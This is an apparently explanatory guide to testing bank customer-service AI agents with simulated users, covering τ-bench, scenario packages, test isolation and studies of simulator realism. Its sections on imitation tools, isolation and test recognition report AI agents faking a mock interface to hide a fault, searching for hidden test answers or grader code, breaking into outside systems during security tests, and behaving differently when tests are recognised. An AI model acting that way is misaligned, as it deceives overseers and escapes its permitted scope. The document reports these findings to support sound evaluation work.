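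Replaying a saved conversation doesn't always reproduce the failure, even if nothing has changed. Jain and colleagues replayed message sequences that had made a model fail, and the failure recurred in 67.2% of trials against the same model and 11.8% against other models. At the 67.2% rate, an unrepaired agent would pass one replay about a third of the time, but five in a row only about 0.4% of the time. Because that rate is an average, the tester should replay each failure several times before the repair to learn how often it recurs, then use the result to decide how many replays to run after the repair.

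A tester can replay a saved conversation in two ways. One is to resend the customer's messages from the beginning, which tests the whole exchange, but the messages may stop making sense if the agent now replies differently. The other is to load the conversation up to the message just before the failure and have the agent write only the next reply. This recreates the situation exactly, though a repaired agent might never have got into it. Both versions are worth keeping, along with the legitimate counterpart.

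A repaired agent may pass these replays and still give in to a slightly different customer. Mishra and colleagues suggest turning the conversations their adversary finds into regression tests or training data, then auditing the repaired agent again. The bank should therefore also keep the original scenario and run the adaptive adversary on it after every repair. The scenario should include the starting records and the customer's goal, but no fixed messages.

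## Building the simulated user and the test environment

The simplest way to test a conversation is to write the customer's messages in advance. For the bank agent, a tester might write three: a request for an $800 limit, a date of birth and a phone number. This works if the agent asks for one detail at a time and accepts any of the four. If the agent asks for an email address instead, the customer still replies with a phone number. If it asks why the customer needs the money, the customer replies with a date of birth. The agent may then repeat its question after the messages have run out, and the test fails even though the agent broke no rule.

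Recording a real conversation and replaying the customer's side has a similar problem, because the customer was responding to one particular agent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *TurnFlow*, a benchmark of 490 conversations in which the user's requirements change along the way. They used scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed. When the model that had failed received the user messages from the successful conversation, it passed in 45.8% of cases. When a model that had passed received the user messages from a failed conversation, it failed in 54.2% of cases. Only 3.6% of verdicts changed when a model received the messages from its own earlier conversation. If a bank replays its old agent's transcripts against a new agent, the results will therefore partly reflect the old agent's behavior.

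A simulated user avoids this by writing each message after reading the agent's latest reply. The adaptive adversary is one kind of simulated user, but most scenarios need an ordinary customer who has a legitimate request, answers questions and ends the conversation when it is resolved.

### How τ-bench and its successors work

Most current designs follow *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which came from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent gets a policy document and tools that read and change a database. The tools enforce some of the policy, for example by returning an error if the agent enters a payment method that the customer doesn't have. The agent has to apply the rest itself, such as the rules on how many bags a passenger may check for free. The simulated user has an instruction that the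 agent never sees, and it reads the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The task includes this preference so that only one final database is correct. Code can then compare the database with the expected one and look for the two amounts in the agent's messages. These checks would also pass an agent that skipped a required confirmation, as Sikaroudi's runs showed. Yao and colleagues found and fixed gaps in their instructions by running an agent, reading the conversation and rewriting the instruction. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and rechecked the ones the agent rarely or never completed.

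In technical support, the agent often needs the customer to do something, so a simulated customer who can only talk is unrealistic. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a telecom company whose simulated customers have a phone and 30 functions they can call to check or change it. In one task, John Smith's phone shows "No Service" because it is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. The agent cannot fix either fault itself, so it asks the customer to turn off airplane mode. The simulated customer calls the function that does this, and the function returns a status bar that still shows no signal. The phone passes the grading code's connection check only after the customer has also reseated the SIM card.

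Since the phone is a program, the simulated user doesn't have to make up what its screen shows. Reviewers found that the simulated user made mistakes in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% for the shop and 47% for the airline. Mistakes that made the task impossible occurred in 6%, 12% and 13% of conversations respectively. (The telecom and shop figures come from 50 conversations each, so 6% and 12% are only three and six conversations.) It is also harder for the agent to direct the customer than to operate the phone itself. Success rates were 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini.

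Sierra released τ³-bench on 18 March 2026. It added the simulated bank, a voice version, and corrections to the older tasks, some of which had specified the wrong actions. Shi and colleagues designed the bank so that some tools belong to the customer, and the agent learns about them only by reading the bank's documents. For the voice version, Sierra's *τ-voice* describes a separate model that decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt, give way or make a listening noise.

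The banking tasks are still difficult. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that the best model at launch completed about 25% of them, and about 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. By 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, and the next two models were within a point of it. None of the three is from Anthropic or OpenAI, either because their models scored lower or because Artificial Analysis hadn't run the newest ones. Voice agents have improved faster, from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, on tasks where the best text agents reach about 85%.

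*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark in the family, tests whether an AI system can build such an agent. It gives coding agents a company's records, a simulated client to question and an interface to the company's systems, then tests the customer-service agents they build with simulated customers. The agents built by Claude Opus 5 passed 23.9% of these tests, compared with 82.2% for agents built by experts who already knew the requirements. For the bank, its agents passed only 5.9%.

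### What goes into a scenario package

A scenario package contains everything needed to rerun one such conversation. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for the bank. It consists of 100 simulated phone calls to Riley, a card-services agent at another fictional bank. Each package has customer and card records to load into a database, a caller profile, a private goal, an accent and speaking style, and one to three assertions that a grader marks as pass or fail. In one scenario, the caller has lost a card, wants a replacement and presses Riley to skip the freeze that must come first. Complex scenarios can also change the database during the call.

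Meyer and colleagues tested eleven voice systems three times each, and the systems completed between 43% and 71% of the calls. All 33 calls in which the caller tried to get past verification with a branch-manager story ended correctly. But when a caller who had failed verification asked which detail was wrong, only 13 of 33 calls ended correctly, because the agent often told them. A script that ended with the refusal would have missed this failure, so it was important that the caller could respond.

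TurnFlow's packages have no database, since the model under test only gives advice, but they control the conversation more closely. An information bank holds the facts of the case and the user's persona. A sequence of aims sets out what the user tries to achieve at each stage and which facts are revealed. The criteria list what the final answer must and must not contain. In one package, a beginner asks for help with a spreadsheet to track stock. The user gradually adds barcode scanning, several shops and demand forecasting, and finally asks for a schedule to build it all within a couple of months. To pass, the model has to recognize that this is now a large software project and reject the schedule. Chen and colleagues also check that the opening message and early aims don't give away the final request. Human reviewers checked 100 packages for three qualities and accepted 87 on all three,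 so a bank that generates its packages should expect to discard or repair some.

The following package for the bank agent is invented:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting records | Maria Keller has a debit card with a $500 daily ATM limit and no increase in the past 24 hours. Her file has her date of birth, email, address and old phone number. |
| Clock | 10:00 on 14 November 2025 |
| Private goal | Get the limit raised to $800 to pay a decorator in cash this afternoon |
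| Known facts | Her date of birth, email, address and new phone number |
| Unknown facts | The bank's rules, and that the bank still has her old number |
| Release of facts | She answers direct questions. If the agent leaves the choice to her, she gives her date of birth first, then her new phone number, then her email. |
| Manner | Polite, brief and in a slight hurry |
| Ending | She has what she came for, the agent has refused twice or passed her to a person, or she has sent ten messages |
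| Criteria | No account change before two details match; the limit ends at $800; no other account data changes; the agent tells her the new limit |

The package also needs version numbers for the agent, the tools and the model that plays Keller, together with that model's full instructions.

This conversation, also invented, shows how the parts work together. The test software loads the records into an empty database and sets the clock. Keller asks for an $800 limit, and the agent asks her to identify herself. She gives her date of birth. It matches, so the agent asks for one more detail, and she gives her new phone number. The scenario is designed to test what the agent does now, when Keller has given two details but only one matches. The agent replies that it cannot verify her with that number and asks for something else. She gives her email address, which matches. The agent logs the verification,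 checks for earlier increases, raises the limit to $800 and tells her. Keller then ends the conversation. Code confirms that the agent called the limit-raising tool only once, after she gave her email address, and that the limit is $800.

In another run, the agent might ask for the email address straight after the date of birth. Keller answers, the agent verifies her, and the wrong phone number never comes up. This is the "false coverage" that *CARE* warns of, so the tester should record whether the wrong number appeared. Chen and colleagues similarly count a conversation with their simulated user as faithful only if it reaches the intended difficulty at the right point and reveals every essential fact without contradicting itself or solving the problem for the model.

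Code can check part of a package before any model runs it. Barres and colleagues assemble their telecom tasks from small faults, each with a function that creates it, the steps that repair it and a test of the result. The software verifies that all the steps together solve the task and that the task remains unsolved until the last step. At the bank, the equivalent check loads Keller's records, confirms that the limit is $500, calls the tool with the correct arguments and confirms that the limit is now $800. This takes a minute and catches a mistyped card number that would otherwise look like the agent's failure.

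### Choices in building the simulated user

The model that plays the customer can affect the score considerably, as the developers of Bloom found when they substituted GPT-5. In TurnFlow the effect was small. On 100 scenarios, two other models in the user's role changed each tested model's pass rate by at most 4%. A likely reason is that TurnFlow leaves less to the model. Its simulator, BRIDGE, builds each message in three steps:

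1. A model reads the reply and notes what the assistant did, what it asked for and whether it violated a requirement.
2. Ordinary code applies fixed priorities to decide what the user does next, such as correcting a mistake, supplying a fact or moving on.
3. A model puts that decision into words that suit the persona.

Whichever method they choose, testers should keep the customer's model and version the same when comparing two agents. Published scores often come from tests with different customer models. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 as the customer, Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and the experiments in *MAD-OPD* (2026) ran τ² with Claude Opus 4.6 and a limit of 300 steps. The customer also adds to the cost, accounting for about 40% of the model charges for a τ² conversation when GPT-4.1 played both parts.

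A simulated user can reveal all the facts at the start, at fixed points or when the agent asks. τ² instructs its simulated customers to wait for the agent's questions and to treat anything outside the scenario as unknown. Instructions alone don't always work. When Chen and colleagues gave a model the whole scenario and let it decide what to reveal, it often ended the conversation too early or let side issues displace the final request. Fixed wording at fixed points prevents this but makes the test easier. On 200 matched cases, models passed 43.5% of the cases with fixed messages and 36.5% with BRIDGE, probably because the fixed messages stated every requirement more explicitly than a user in conversation would.

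A model can't reveal a fact it doesn't have, so Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues gave their simulated client instructions that include only the facts it is allowed to discuss. Each fact has an identifier, so the researchers know which ones the coding agent obtained and which it never asked about. For the same reason, Keller's instructions should leave out the rule about two details. If the model saw the rule, it might have her say "I suppose you need one more", and an agent that had forgotten to ask would then pass. Shi and colleagues warn in *τ-Knowledge* that many simulated users inadvertently tell the agent what should happen next.

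The simulated customer usually decides when the conversation stops. In τ², the simulated user writes one of three markers, for a satisfied customer, a transfer to another agent, or a situation that the scenario doesn't cover. The third often indicates a gap in the package, which a tester can repair instead of recording a failure. Riley's callers can also give up, so an agent can't pass by stalling. VAmoS Bench counted calls that never connected as failures. That is right for a voice product, because an unanswered call is a failure for the customer too. But a crash in the bank's own test software isn't evidence about the agent, so the bank should rerun the test.

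A simulated user's persona affects how well the agent does. Barres and colleagues gave some simulated telecom customers the persona of a 41-year-old office administrator with average technical skills, and others that of a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds phones overwhelming. Agents generally did better with the administrator. With no persona, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse, so leaving the persona blank isn't neutral. Fixed personas are best for comparing versions of an agent, since otherwise a new version may get easier customers. New personas are better for finding failures, as long as the tester saves each one with its transcript. More varied personas don't necessarily make the simulated customers more realistic.

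### What a current product provides

Commercial tools supply some of these parts and leave others to the tester. Databricks' *Conversation simulation* describes an experimental feature of MLflow, an open-source platform for developing machine-learning systems. Each test case needs a goal and can have a persona and a context. MLflow can also derive goals and personas from records of real conversations. The tester chooses the model that plays the user and supplies a function that passes the conversation to the agent and returns the agent's reply. A conversation ends when the simulated user judges that its goal has been achieved or when it reaches the turn limit, which is ten by default.

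This is enough to start testing an assistant that only answers questions. For the bank, Keller's goal would be to get an $800 limit. The facts she knows would have to go in the goal or the persona, because the context goes to the agent's function. Databricks describes no field for unknown facts, starting records or a database reset. The tester can add a reset by having the function use each conversation's different session identifier to create a separate copy of the database.

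The stopping rule can also end a conversation too early or too late. If the agent says the limit is $800 without calling the tool, the simulated user may consider the goal achieved and leave. In a scenario where the agent should refuse, a correct agent never fulfils the user's goal, so the user normally keeps asking until the turn limit. A better goal for that scenario is to find out whether the bank will raise the limit, and to accept a clear refusal.

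### Records left over from earlier runs

If the tester doesn't restore Keller's records between runs, the 24-hour rule blocks every increase after the first, and even a perfect agent fails the later tests. Worse, if an earlier run left the limit at $800, an agent that does nothing and claims it succeeded will pass a check of the final limit.

The usual remedy is to create a new environment for every conversation. In VAmoS Bench, each call gets its own container (an isolated copy of the software) with a newly loaded PostgreSQL database. Microsoft's ThinkingBox gives the agent isolated tool sessions and grades the records the agent leaves behind (Kundu, 2026, *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*). Separate databases also let tests run in parallel. In a shared database, two copies of Keller could ask for an increase in the same minute, and the 24-hour rule would apply to the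 second request.

A database reset doesn't restore everything. The agent may keep notes on past customers, a search service may return records from its cache, and the clock may have moved past midnight. A simple check is to run the same scenario twice, then once more after a different scenario, and compare what the tools return before the agent changes anything. If the results differ, something has survived the reset.

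### Real tools or simulated ones

Ideally, the agent under test uses the same tool code as the product, connected to a test database. VAmoS Bench comes close: its five tools run real database queries, so a lookup can fail or return two cards, as it might in production. If that isn't possible, the next best option is a program that imitates the tools and keeps its data in one place, as in τ-bench. The least reliable option is to have a language model invent the results, because they can contradict each other, as with Agent Seer. If a lookup still returns $500 after the agent has raised Keller's limit, the agent may reasonably raise it again, but the grader may see an agent that raised the limit twice in one day.

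Imitations also often lack the faults of real systems. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues planted faults in some of the company interfaces that their coding agents had to use. In one case, a booking succeeded but reported a timeout. All the coding agents noticed this fault, but some of the customer-service agents they built still told customers that the booking had failed, or tried to book again. In a less obvious case, a search returned only its first page of results with a marker for the next page, and none of the coding agents noticed. The bank should include at least the timeout among its scenarios. If the tool raises the limit but reports a timeout, the agent should look up the current limit before it tells Keller anything.

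An imitation can hide a fault in the agent if the same developer writes both. One coding agent in that study wrote its own imitation of the company's interface. When its booking process kept failing against the real interface, it extended the imitation so that the booking appeared to work, tested against that, and submitted the agent with the fault still there. A team can guard against this by sending the same requests to the imitation and to the real service's test version and comparing the replies.

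### Keeping tests away from real systems

A test agent with the wrong password or address can change a real customer's account or email a real customer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. This happened because the models had been told they were in a simulation, while a misconfiguration gave them real internet access.

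Instructions to the model can't provide this safeguard, so it has to be built into the network and the permissions. The coding agents in *τ^τ-Bench* worked in a container that had no internet access and could reach only the models they needed and the simulated company's interface. A second container with no network connection did the scoring. At the bank, the test system should have passwords that production rejects, and an email service that stores messages instead of sending them. Before each batch of tests, a script can try to reach an outside website and the production database, and stop the batch if either responds.

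Isolation should also keep the expected answers away from whatever is being tested. In 17% to 42% of the *τ^τ-Bench* runs, depending on the coding tool, the coding agent attempted something close to cheating, such as searching for the hidden test data or reading the grader's code. None of these attempts succeeded, because the answers weren't in the container. The bank's agent can probably access only its own tools, but if one of them searches internal documents, those documents mustn't include the scenario packages.

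### When the model recognises a test

A model that notices it is being tested may be more careful than it would be with a real customer, so the test overstates its safety. It may also be less careful if it concludes that its actions have no consequences. In the incidents above, Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) is the second major version of an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, runs test conversations with another. The update tries to make these conversations harder to recognise as tests. It distinguishes between cues that come from the task and cues that come from the environment. A scenario about misuse of authority has to give the model some authority, even if that looks suspicious. Environmental cues, such as implausible users, inconsistent tool results and obviously planted temptations,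 can be avoided.

Anthropic rewrote the instructions for its scenarios with more specific names, places and background, so that the auditor had less to invent, and moved the temptations later in the conversation. It also added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's contributions before the tested model receives it and requests a rewrite if it is implausible. Anthropic then tested ten models with two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the rate of remarks about being tested fell by a median of 21.7% with the new instructions alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 47.3% with both. These are relative reductions, so a model that had remarked on the test in 20% of conversations would do so in about 10.5% with both changes.

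The measure counts recognition only when it appears in a model's reasoning. Anthropic expects silent recognition to fall as well but has no firm evidence of how much. With the added realism, several models also took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was probably because some models had missed the less obvious temptations. A lower failure rate after a realistic rewrite may therefore mean that the agent never faced the difficulty, which is another reason to record whether Keller's wrong phone number came up.

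The bank can easily remove many of the avoidable cues by giving customers ordinary names instead of "Test User 7", filling their accounts with a few years of varied transactions, and keeping any mention of a mock server out of error messages. The tester can check whether such cues affect the agent by running each scenario many times with them and many times without. If the agent insists on a second detail more often when the customer is called "Test User 7", the results with that name overstate how well it will protect real customers.

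## How closely simulated users match real people

A simulated Maria Keller can be a poor test of the bank's agent even if she has an ordinary name, a few years of transactions and a good reason to want $800. She might break her instructions, for instance by giving her email address before the agent has asked for anything. Or she might follow them exactly, but in courteous full paragraphs that a customer in a hurry probably wouldn't write. A tester can find broken instructions by comparing the transcript with the scenario package, but needs conversations with real people to find unrealistic behaviour.

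A simulator that stays on task may not sound like a person, as Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to play a chatbot's user, conveyed 79.7% of the information in its instructions on average, but only 10.2% of its conversations passed for a person's. UserLM-8B, a small model trained on real users' messages, passed for a person in 50.2% of conversations but conveyed only 64.2% of the information.

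### Does the simulated user follow its instructions?

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, graded the customer instead of the agent. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models take turns as the customer in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, including the simulated bank. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria per task from the customer's private instructions, and had to quote the passage behind each one. After GPT-5.6 Sol had reviewed the criteria, Opus graded the transcripts without knowing which model had played the customer. The result is the User Fidelity Score:

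UFS = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of conversations, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if the customer met criterion j in conversation i and 0 if not. These values are multiplied together, so a conversation scores zero if the customer breaks any criterion. The tasks had 5.7 criteria on average, so a model with an independent 97% chance of meeting each one would score about 0.84. The most faithful model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.864, and the least faithful, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 0.599.

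When only the model simulating the customer changed, the agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In the online shop it ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. In the bank, where the agent failed most tasks whichever model simulated the customer, it ranged only from 41.2% to 45.8%.

Most of the simulated customers' mistakes also don't show up in success rates. In 24.4% of the conversations that the agent completed successfully, the customer had broken its instructions. The most common mistake was giving information too early. One telecom customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002", although it was supposed to wait for the agent's questions.

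The task reward doesn't show when a simulated customer gives details too early, because it depends mainly on the final database. If Keller's first message contains her date of birth and her email address, the agent can verify her, raise the limit and leave the records that the test expects without ever asking for a second detail, which is what the scenario was meant to test. Jain and Sandhu found 480 failures of this kind, and the agent's success rate was only 4.3 points lower on average when they occurred. It was 51.5 points lower in the 134 cases in which the customer departed from its goal. A tester who watches only the success rate will therefore notice customers who depart from their goal, but not those who volunteer too much. Even in successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer disclosed details early.

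The fidelity score has its own weaknesses. Opus wrote and applied the criteria, and one author checked a sample of its work. In the telecom tasks, code can check whether the customer carried out a required step on the phone. Jain and Sandhu found 54 conversations with a missing step, and the customer had passed every applicable criterion in 23 of them, so code should check the customer's actions wherever it can.

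A high score doesn't make a simulated customer realistic, either. In the chatbot conversations that Gul and colleagues studied, real users gave 56% of the relevant information in their first message, compared with 70–77% for two prompted models. A Keller who only answers questions is useful for testing whether the agent asks them, but she volunteers less than many real customers do.

### Does it behave like a person?

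In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of simulated users with real people on such tasks. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators.

Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four compare behaviour, one compares how often the agent succeeds, and one compares the ratings that people and models give the agent afterwards. Each behavioural score averages several measures of the form

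100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's rate of some behaviour and H is the human rate. GPT-4o used polite words such as "please" in 49.0% of its messages and people did so in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0. When the researchers compared separate groups of people with one another, the figure was 92.7.

The behavioural scores cover style, information, uncertainty and reactions to errors. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. They also gave less information at a time. When the agent asked for a name, ZIP code and order number, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three messages, while the person needed eight.

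GPT-4o also hedged twice as often as people, and in one exchange it wrote that it was crossing its fingers that an email address would work. It reacted more mildly to mistakes. After the agent opened the wrong booking, a participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it, whereas GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

All this makes the agent's work easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and at a higher rate with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. More capable models didn't reliably simulate customers better. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 on the index, below GPT-4o mini's 72.1. Prompting for more realistic behavior didn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal facts gradually, express doubt and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks it became less polite, as intended, but expressed doubt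 twice as often as people and showed no more emotion than before. Its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The index has limits too. It detects politeness and frustration by matching words, and it counts angry words anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. The participants were also paid to act as customers, and someone pretending to return an air purifier may be more patient than someone whose purifier is broken.

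In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave simulated users ten faults, such as approving broken work, favouring one agent or pursuing a different goal. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of them. Methods from three other studies detected five or six, and the researchers' own method detected all ten, though they had designed it with such faults in mind. The conversations were about making things like web apps and games, which the index wasn't built for. Still, a simulated customer can have a human-like style and ignore what the agent has done. Keller, for example, should object if the agent tells her that her new limit is $8,000.

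Real customers also give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated user in the original τ-bench ends the conversation only when its goal is satisfied. A bank that tests with this kind of simulated user can't learn how many real customers would leave after the third request for identification.

### Which people does it resemble?

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked in *Lost in Simulation* whether simulated users represent some people better than others. They tested a GPT-4o agent in τ-bench's shop. The agent's success rate on all 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending on which of four models played the customer.

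They then gave 18 of the tasks to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants described themselves as speakers of either Standard American English or African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Simulated users, also played by GPT-4o, had sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty. The calibration gap is the average difference, ignoring its sign, between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users at each level. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

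| Participants | Calibration gap (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance. The difference between the American dialects was statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

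Telling the simulator where its character lives does not reliably narrow the gap. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the character an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, the gap for Indian participants shrank by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya widened the gap by 8.6 points.

### Do simulators flatter the agent or understate it?

The two studies with human participants seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators make an agent look better than it is. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators understate the agent on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones. Their designs differ in nearly every respect:

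| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks compared with people | 165, shop and airline | 18, shop only |
| Simulators compared with people | 31 | GPT-4o |
| Source of difficulty levels | Average over all the simulators | Five runs with the GPT-4o simulator |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Success with simulated users | Usually higher, up to 77.8% | 50.0% |

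These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the average and the other is about the pattern across levels of difficulty, so both can be true. In the smaller study, too, the agent scored higher on average with simulated users than with real people, by about 5 points.

The result for the hardest tasks also partly reflects how the researchers chose them. The agent had failed these tasks in all five simulated runs, so its success rate with simulated users was 0% by definition, and its rate with people could only be the same or higher. If the agent's true success rate with simulated users on a task is 30%, it will still fail five runs in a row about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The task will then count as impossible, even though a sixth run would have a 30% chance of success. American participants succeeded on 30.8% of attempts at this level, but without fresh simulated runs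 on the same tasks, we can't tell how much of that is due to a difference between people and simulators.

This explanation doesn't account for the results on the moderate tasks. Simulated users had succeeded on these 60% of the time, while American participants succeeded 39.0% of the time, and there is no reason to expect a new set of simulated runs to fall that far. The finding rests on only three tasks, but it agrees with Zhou and colleagues' results.

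The choice of participants also matters. By design, about half of the Americans in the smaller study spoke African American Vernacular English. Speakers of Standard American English of all ages had a success rate of 50.6%, almost identical to the simulated 50.0%, so the overstatement in the American average comes entirely from the other group. Even for the Standard American English speakers, the calibration gap was 11.7 points, and the averages matched only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. GPT-4o, which simulated the users in the smaller study, was one of the better matches on outcomes in the larger study, where its calibration gap was 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 between groups of people.

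The two studies don't justify a fixed correction, such as subtracting 10 points from every simulated score, because the size of the error depends on the simulator, the tasks and the customers.

Conversations with simulated users and with people can also have similar success rates but fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of the human ones. Human users caused 62.2% of the failures in their own conversations, typically by misunderstanding something or doing only part of what the task required. These failures still matter to a bank, because a better agent would cope with a customer who misreads a question.

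### Do models trained to act as users help?

Developers train ordinary assistants to be helpful, explicit and thorough, and the assistants still behave this way when simulating a customer. An alternative is to train a model on users' messages from real conversations.

Gul and colleagues trained their model, UserLM-2.0, in two stages. They first taught it to predict real users' messages to chatbots. They then had it take part in whole conversations and rewarded it for conveying the required information, stopping at the right time and fooling a detector, a second model that classifies users as simulated or real. They retrained the detector every 25 steps. When they left it unchanged, the simulator settled on a narrow range of message lengths that fooled little besides that detector.

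A conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the information, ended properly, avoided basic faults and fooled at least one of three detectors. By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier trained model, 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.2% for real users. A hundred valid conversations cost an estimated $0.11 with UserLM-2.0 and $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But fooling one detector in three is a lenient standard. UserLM-2.0 also did worse when the instructions contained seven pieces of information, with only 12.6% of its conversations valid.

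Training also made models sound more human in other studies. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) reports that a model judge found a trained model with 8 billion parameters more human-like than GPT-5, whose replies were wordy and full of hedges. In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) scored six simulators on human-likeness, not task success, and a small trained model beat several much larger general ones on most measures. They also found such judgements unstable, with the same simulator's similarity to real users ranging from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on which model did the judging. Simulators that judges found realistic didn't necessarily match the range of vocabulary that real people use.

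For testing, it matters more whether the agent succeeds about as often as it would with people. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent on τ-bench succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users, but in 82.4–84.4% when three leading general models played the customer. With models trained to simulate users, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 points of the human rate. That would be a strong argument for training, but the human figure may come from an earlier study with a different agent. *MIMESIS* names GPT-5.5 as the agent, yet 63.6% is exactly the rate that Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If the figure is theirs, part of the roughly 20-point difference between real users and the general models may be due to a better agent.

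The four specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tested, however, had index scores between 46.9 and 67.2, all well below the best general models. The agent did worse with them than with people, apparently because they couldn't follow a complicated role. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports a finding by Naous and colleagues that more realistic simulated users substantially lower an assistant's apparent performance. Realism may well have that effect, but the finding should be treated with caution because simulated users that forget their task will also lower performance.

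The trained model from the MIMESIS study also came last of six simulators when Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested it on 351 real sessions. It matched the overall habits of real users fairly well but often failed to reproduce the goals, requirements or manner of the particular person it was simulating. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the work involved files that the model had no access to, and the winning simulator was the researchers' own.

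A trained user model is therefore a reasonable addition to the bank's tests, but a poor choice as the only simulated customer. UserLM-2.0 was trained on chats that involved no tools or records, and a scenario like Keller's depends on her giving the right detail at the right moment. A general model with strict instructions is probably safer for testing the identity rule, and a trained user model is probably better for testing how the agent handles messages like "Daiki Johnson 80273".

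### Checking a simulator before relying on it

The tester should read the simulator's transcripts before looking at how the agent did. For Keller, this means checking whether she volunteered a second detail, invented a fact, claimed to have done something she hadn't, or left before her instructions allowed. The tester should check the conversations that the agent passed as well as those it failed. Reading only the failures, and rerunning those in which Keller made a mistake, would remove the mistakes that hurt the agent but keep those that helped it.

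These checks also give the tester a way to choose a model. Jain and Sandhu's rule is to set a minimum fidelity and take the cheapest model that reaches it. Their results for four of the models, at August 2026 prices, were:

| Model playing the customer | Fidelity, all domains | Fidelity, bank | Cost per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.752 | 0.753 | $6.30 |
| Gemma 31B | 0.845 | 0.835 | $17.50 |
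| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.864 | 0.876 | $55.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.778 | 0.885 | $184.10 |

The rule selects Gemma with a minimum of 0.84 across all domains. Sonnet costs ten times as much and is less faithful overall, but in the bank it was the most faithful of the seven models. A tester should therefore measure fidelity on a few dozen of the bank's own scenarios instead of relying on a published average.

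Next, the tester repeats the scenarios with a second user model, preferably from another developer. If a new version of the agent beats the old one with both user models, the improvement probably isn't a quirk of one simulator. If the ranking reverses, the tester should read the transcripts where the results differ before drawing a conclusion. Agreement between the two models is still weak evidence of how the agent will do with real people, since general-purpose models tend to be too polite and too forthcoming in the same ways.

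Some of the conversations therefore need human customers. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full set of tasks with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard tasks. The bank could recruit people who resemble its customers in age, dialect and first language, and give them Keller's facts and goal but no script. It can also compare the recruits' and simulator's messages with records of real customer chats, where nobody was playing a role.

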